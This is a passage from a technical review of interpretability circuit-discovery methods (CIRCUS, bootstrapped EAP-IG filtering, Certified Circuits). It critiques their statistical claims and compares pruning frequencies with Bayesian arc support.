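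The consensus retains more influence than the 625 strongest edges of the union, 0.78 against 0.73. This compares two ways of pruning, and the difference probably comes from removing weak nodes before choosing edges, which leaves fewer edges that lead nowhere. The ratio of union to consensus, 40 or 28, also depends on the range of settings. A wider range would raise it, because milder settings can only enlarge the union and more severe ones can only shrink the consensus.

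On the same prompt, 6,214 of the remaining edges have intermediate scores and high influence. They account for 45 percent of the union's total influence, and Parekh recommends showing them as possible alternative routes rather than treating them as noise.

### The patching check

Parekh tested the consensus on the actual model by setting the activations at a random half of all combinations of layer and token position to zero. Restoring the original activations at the consensus positions raised the correct token's logit by 19.4 on average. Restoring the same number of positions outside the consensus, matched by layer and type of position, raised it by 1.6. Restoring the consensus positions had the larger effect on 17 of 20 prompts (p = 0.0026).

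The result was weaker when Parekh replaced the activations with those from another prompt instead of zeros. Average recovery was then 7.3 for the consensus and 0.4 for the matched positions, but the consensus had higher recovery on only 13 of 20 prompts (p = 0.26).

These tests are fair evidence that the consensus contains important parts of the model. They can't show that an edge with a score of 1 matters more than one with a score of 0.67, because they restore whole positions rather than single edges. Testing the score would require comparing the consensus with an equally large circuit chosen by influence alone.

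### A score without a likelihood

The March version describes the score as an edge's "selection probability over the design set", where the design set is the list of settings. This is more accurate than the paper's analogy with posterior probabilities, because the score is the probability that a setting drawn at random from the list keeps the edge.

A posterior also averages over alternatives, but it weights each one by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the data. CIRCUS gives every pruning setting a weight of 1/B. These equal weights could be called a prior over thresholds, but no observation can update them, because pruning thresholds don't predict data and so have no likelihood.

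This makes the score easy to change without new data. Suppose the node threshold is fixed and an edge is so weak that it survives only when the edge threshold is above 97 percent.

| Edge thresholds on the list | Settings that keep the edge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 96%, 98% | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 95%, 96%, 98%, 98.5%, 99%, 99.5% | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 93%, 94%, 95%, 96%, 98% | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |

The paper suggests rejecting edges with scores below a threshold such as 0.5. Adding three lenient settings raises this edge's score above that threshold, even though the prompt, the model and the edge's weight stay the same.

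Arc support depends on the list of candidate graphs too, but evidence can overrule the list. Suppose the data are 10,000 times as probable with an arc as without it. If one third of the prior probability lies on graphs with the arc, its support is 0.9998. If two thirds does, its support is 0.99995. (Within a Markov equivalence class, the data can't do this for the direction of an arc.)

Parekh's results depend heavily on the list of pruning settings. With three settings, 6,917 edges had a score above 0.5. With a grid of 25 settings for the same attribution graph, only 1,588 had a score of at least 0.5, and the consensus shrank from 625 edges to 180. Both lists included the same strictest pair of thresholds, so the consensus would not have shrunk if the pruned graphs in the larger grid were perfectly nested. The likely reason is that edge pruning starts from the nodes that remain after node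 pruning. An edge can pass the 95 percent threshold when few nodes remain but fail it when a milder node threshold brings in more competitors.

Parekh also gives a bootstrap interval of 180 to 265 edges for the size of the consensus. The interval comes from resampling the 25 settings, so it reflects the choice of settings rather than uncertainty about the model. It begins at the estimate because leaving out settings can't shrink the consensus.

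The score is still useful. Of the 25,478 edges in the union, 73 percent appear under only one of the three settings, and anyone shown a drawing of the circuit should know which edges depend on an arbitrary threshold. But agreement between settings can't reveal errors that all the graphs share. For example, attribution graphs leave out effects that work by changing attention patterns, so edges for those effects would be missing under every setting. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns in the acronym example.

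### Bootstrapped edge selection

CIRCUS cites *Stability Selection* (2008) for its frequencies, but that method varies the data rather than the pruning choices. It repeatedly draws subsamples, selects variables from each, and keeps the variables selected in a large fraction of them. These frequencies depend on the evidence, because a variable whose selection depends on a few unusual observations goes unselected in many subsamples.

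In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) calculated EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples of prompts. They did this for a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), in which teams try to find small circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour. Among edges with a non-negligible average score, 9.1 percent had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others on IOI in GPT-2 small, as did 6.5 percent on multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5.

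To filter out such edges, they calculated an interval for each one,

μ ± 1.96 σ/√10

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its ten scores. They kept the edge if the whole interval lay on one side of a fixed threshold.

This interval is too narrow. The standard deviation between bootstrap samples estimates how much the score would vary with new prompts. Dividing it by √10 estimates how much the average of ten bootstrap samples would vary if the same prompts were resampled. If the scores are roughly normal, the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true average only about 45 percent of the time. With a threshold of zero, about 55 percent of edges with no average effect would pass the filter. With 100 bootstrap samples, about 85 percent would pass, even though the prompts are the same. Leaving out the division would give the usual bootstrap interval.

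The filter still improved one of the competition's two measures, task performance averaged over circuits of different sizes. On the validation data, it raised this average in all six combinations of model and task. On the test data, the filter and a new method of assembling the circuit together raised it in four of six.

The second measure is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. By this measure, the filter alone worsened four of the six validation results. For IOI in Qwen 2.5, the distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that oppose the correct answer, but then it no longer describes what the model does. An edge that passes the filter has a fairly consistent sign across resampled prompts, but it may not help describe the model.

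Another entry in the competition, also called *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined the edge scores of several discovery methods. Averaging the scores gave the best results, ahead of taking the lowest, which works like an intersection of circuits, or the highest, which works like a union. This is some evidence against requiring unanimous agreement, as the CIRCUS consensus does, although the entry varied the discovery method rather than the threshold.

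### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) go further in *Certified Circuits* by offering a mathematical guarantee. They delete each prompt from the data set with probability d, run the discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They label a component or edge "in" if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and "out" if the method omits it in more than that share. Otherwise they abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

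Their theorem concerns edits to the data set, meaning added, removed or replaced prompts. It promises that no "in" or "out" decision changes after up to r edits, where r is

log(1.5 − τ) / log d

rounded down. With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, for example, r is 1. The reasoning behind the formula is short. All r edited prompts drop out of a run with probability dʳ, and the edits can't affect such a run. They can therefore change an edge's selection frequency by at most 1 − dʳ. The formula gives the largest r for which a frequency above τ must stay above one half.

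The published proof, however, covers only whether an edge appears in more than half of the runs, not whether its frequency meets the threshold τ = 0.95. Suppose the method selects an edge unless one odd prompt is present. Without that prompt, the edge's frequency is 1 and it is "in". Adding the prompt lowers the frequency to 0.6, the chance that a run deletes the prompt, so the edge is no longer "in", although r allows one edit. The theorem as stated is therefore false. The proof does show that an edge selected in more than 95 percent of runs would still appear in most runs after one edit. Guaranteeing that the edge stays "in" under the 0.95 rule would require an original frequency above 1.35, but a frequency cannot exceed 1.

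Some of the largest guarantees for GPT-2 small use d = 0.99 on only 100 prompts, so the average run contains one prompt and 37 percent of runs contain none. An edge that the method never selects without prompts could appear in at most 63 percent of runs, too few for any threshold in the study. If the program redraws empty samples, it avoids this problem, but the formula no longer applies. For τ = 0.95, even the majority decision would then be safe against about 33 replaced prompts instead of the 59 that the formula gives.

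The method does well at finding small circuits. On IOI, its circuit kept 12.9 percent of GPT-2 small's edges, against 30 percent for EAP-IG, and both had perfect accuracy on new prompts. On Greater-Than, it kept 1 percent, against 4 percent for EAP-IG. Anani and colleagues chose the best of several values of τ and d for each task, which gives their method some advantage over EAP-IG.

The threshold τ is described as the required "posterior mass", but the method has no posterior. An inclusion frequency of 0.95 means that the discovery algorithm selects the edge in 95 percent of random subsets of these prompts. The reported 99.9 percent confidence applies only to the claim, based on 1,000 runs, that this frequency exceeds τ. An algorithm with a consistent bias would select the same wrong edge in nearly every run, and that edge would receive the same certificate.

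### Frequencies and arc support side by side

Frequencies have practical advantages. CIRCUS combines pruned graphs in a few milliseconds. In a test on an image classifier, 1,000 runs took Anani and colleagues only 2.4 times as long as one run, because they calculated each image's scores once and reused them. Frequencies also work for graphs with tens of thousands of edges. Because they need no statistical model of the activations, they avoid the false certainty that a wrong likelihood can produce, a problem that bagged posteriors only partly correct.

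A posterior makes its assumptions explicit, so another researcher can change the prior or the noise model and see which arcs depend on that choice. It can also include existing knowledge, which for a circuit could come from earlier patching results. *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes how often a method selects a variable from the probability that the variable is relevant, given the data and background knowledge. It shows that prior knowledge can reduce the variance of such probabilities.

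The difference is clearest for claims about several edges at once. If CIRCUS gives each edge in a three-edge path a score of 0.9 and the settings are nested, the whole path also scores 0.9, because the same settings remove all three edges. With a posterior under a fixed order of computation, where different variables have independent parent sets, the probability that all three arcs are present is 0.73 if each has a support of 0.9. Counting whole paths in resampled circuits would measure how often the method finds the path, not the probability that the path exists.

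A study could report both edge frequencies and arc support if it had enough prompts on which the same features are active. For each edge, it could average the attribution weights over the prompts, apply a list of pruning settings fixed in advance, and repeat the calculation on resampled prompts. It could then calculate arc support from the recorded activations and state the prior and score it used. The table gives invented results for four possible parents of a feature T.

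| Edge | Kept by pruning settings | Same sign in resampled prompt sets | Arc support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→T | 25 of 25 | 99% | 0.99 |
| B→T | 25 of 25 | 70% | 0.40 |
| C→T | 3 of 25 | 99% | 0.98 |
| D→T | 0 of 25 | – | 0.97 |

The pruning score alone would rank A→T and B→T equally, but the large average weight of B→T seems to come from a few prompts. C→T looks like a weak but consistent effect, which most settings remove because it is small. D→T has no weight in the attribution graph. D may influence T by changing the attention patterns, or the two features may share a cause that is missing from the data. Patching D while letting the attention patterns change would distinguish these explanations.
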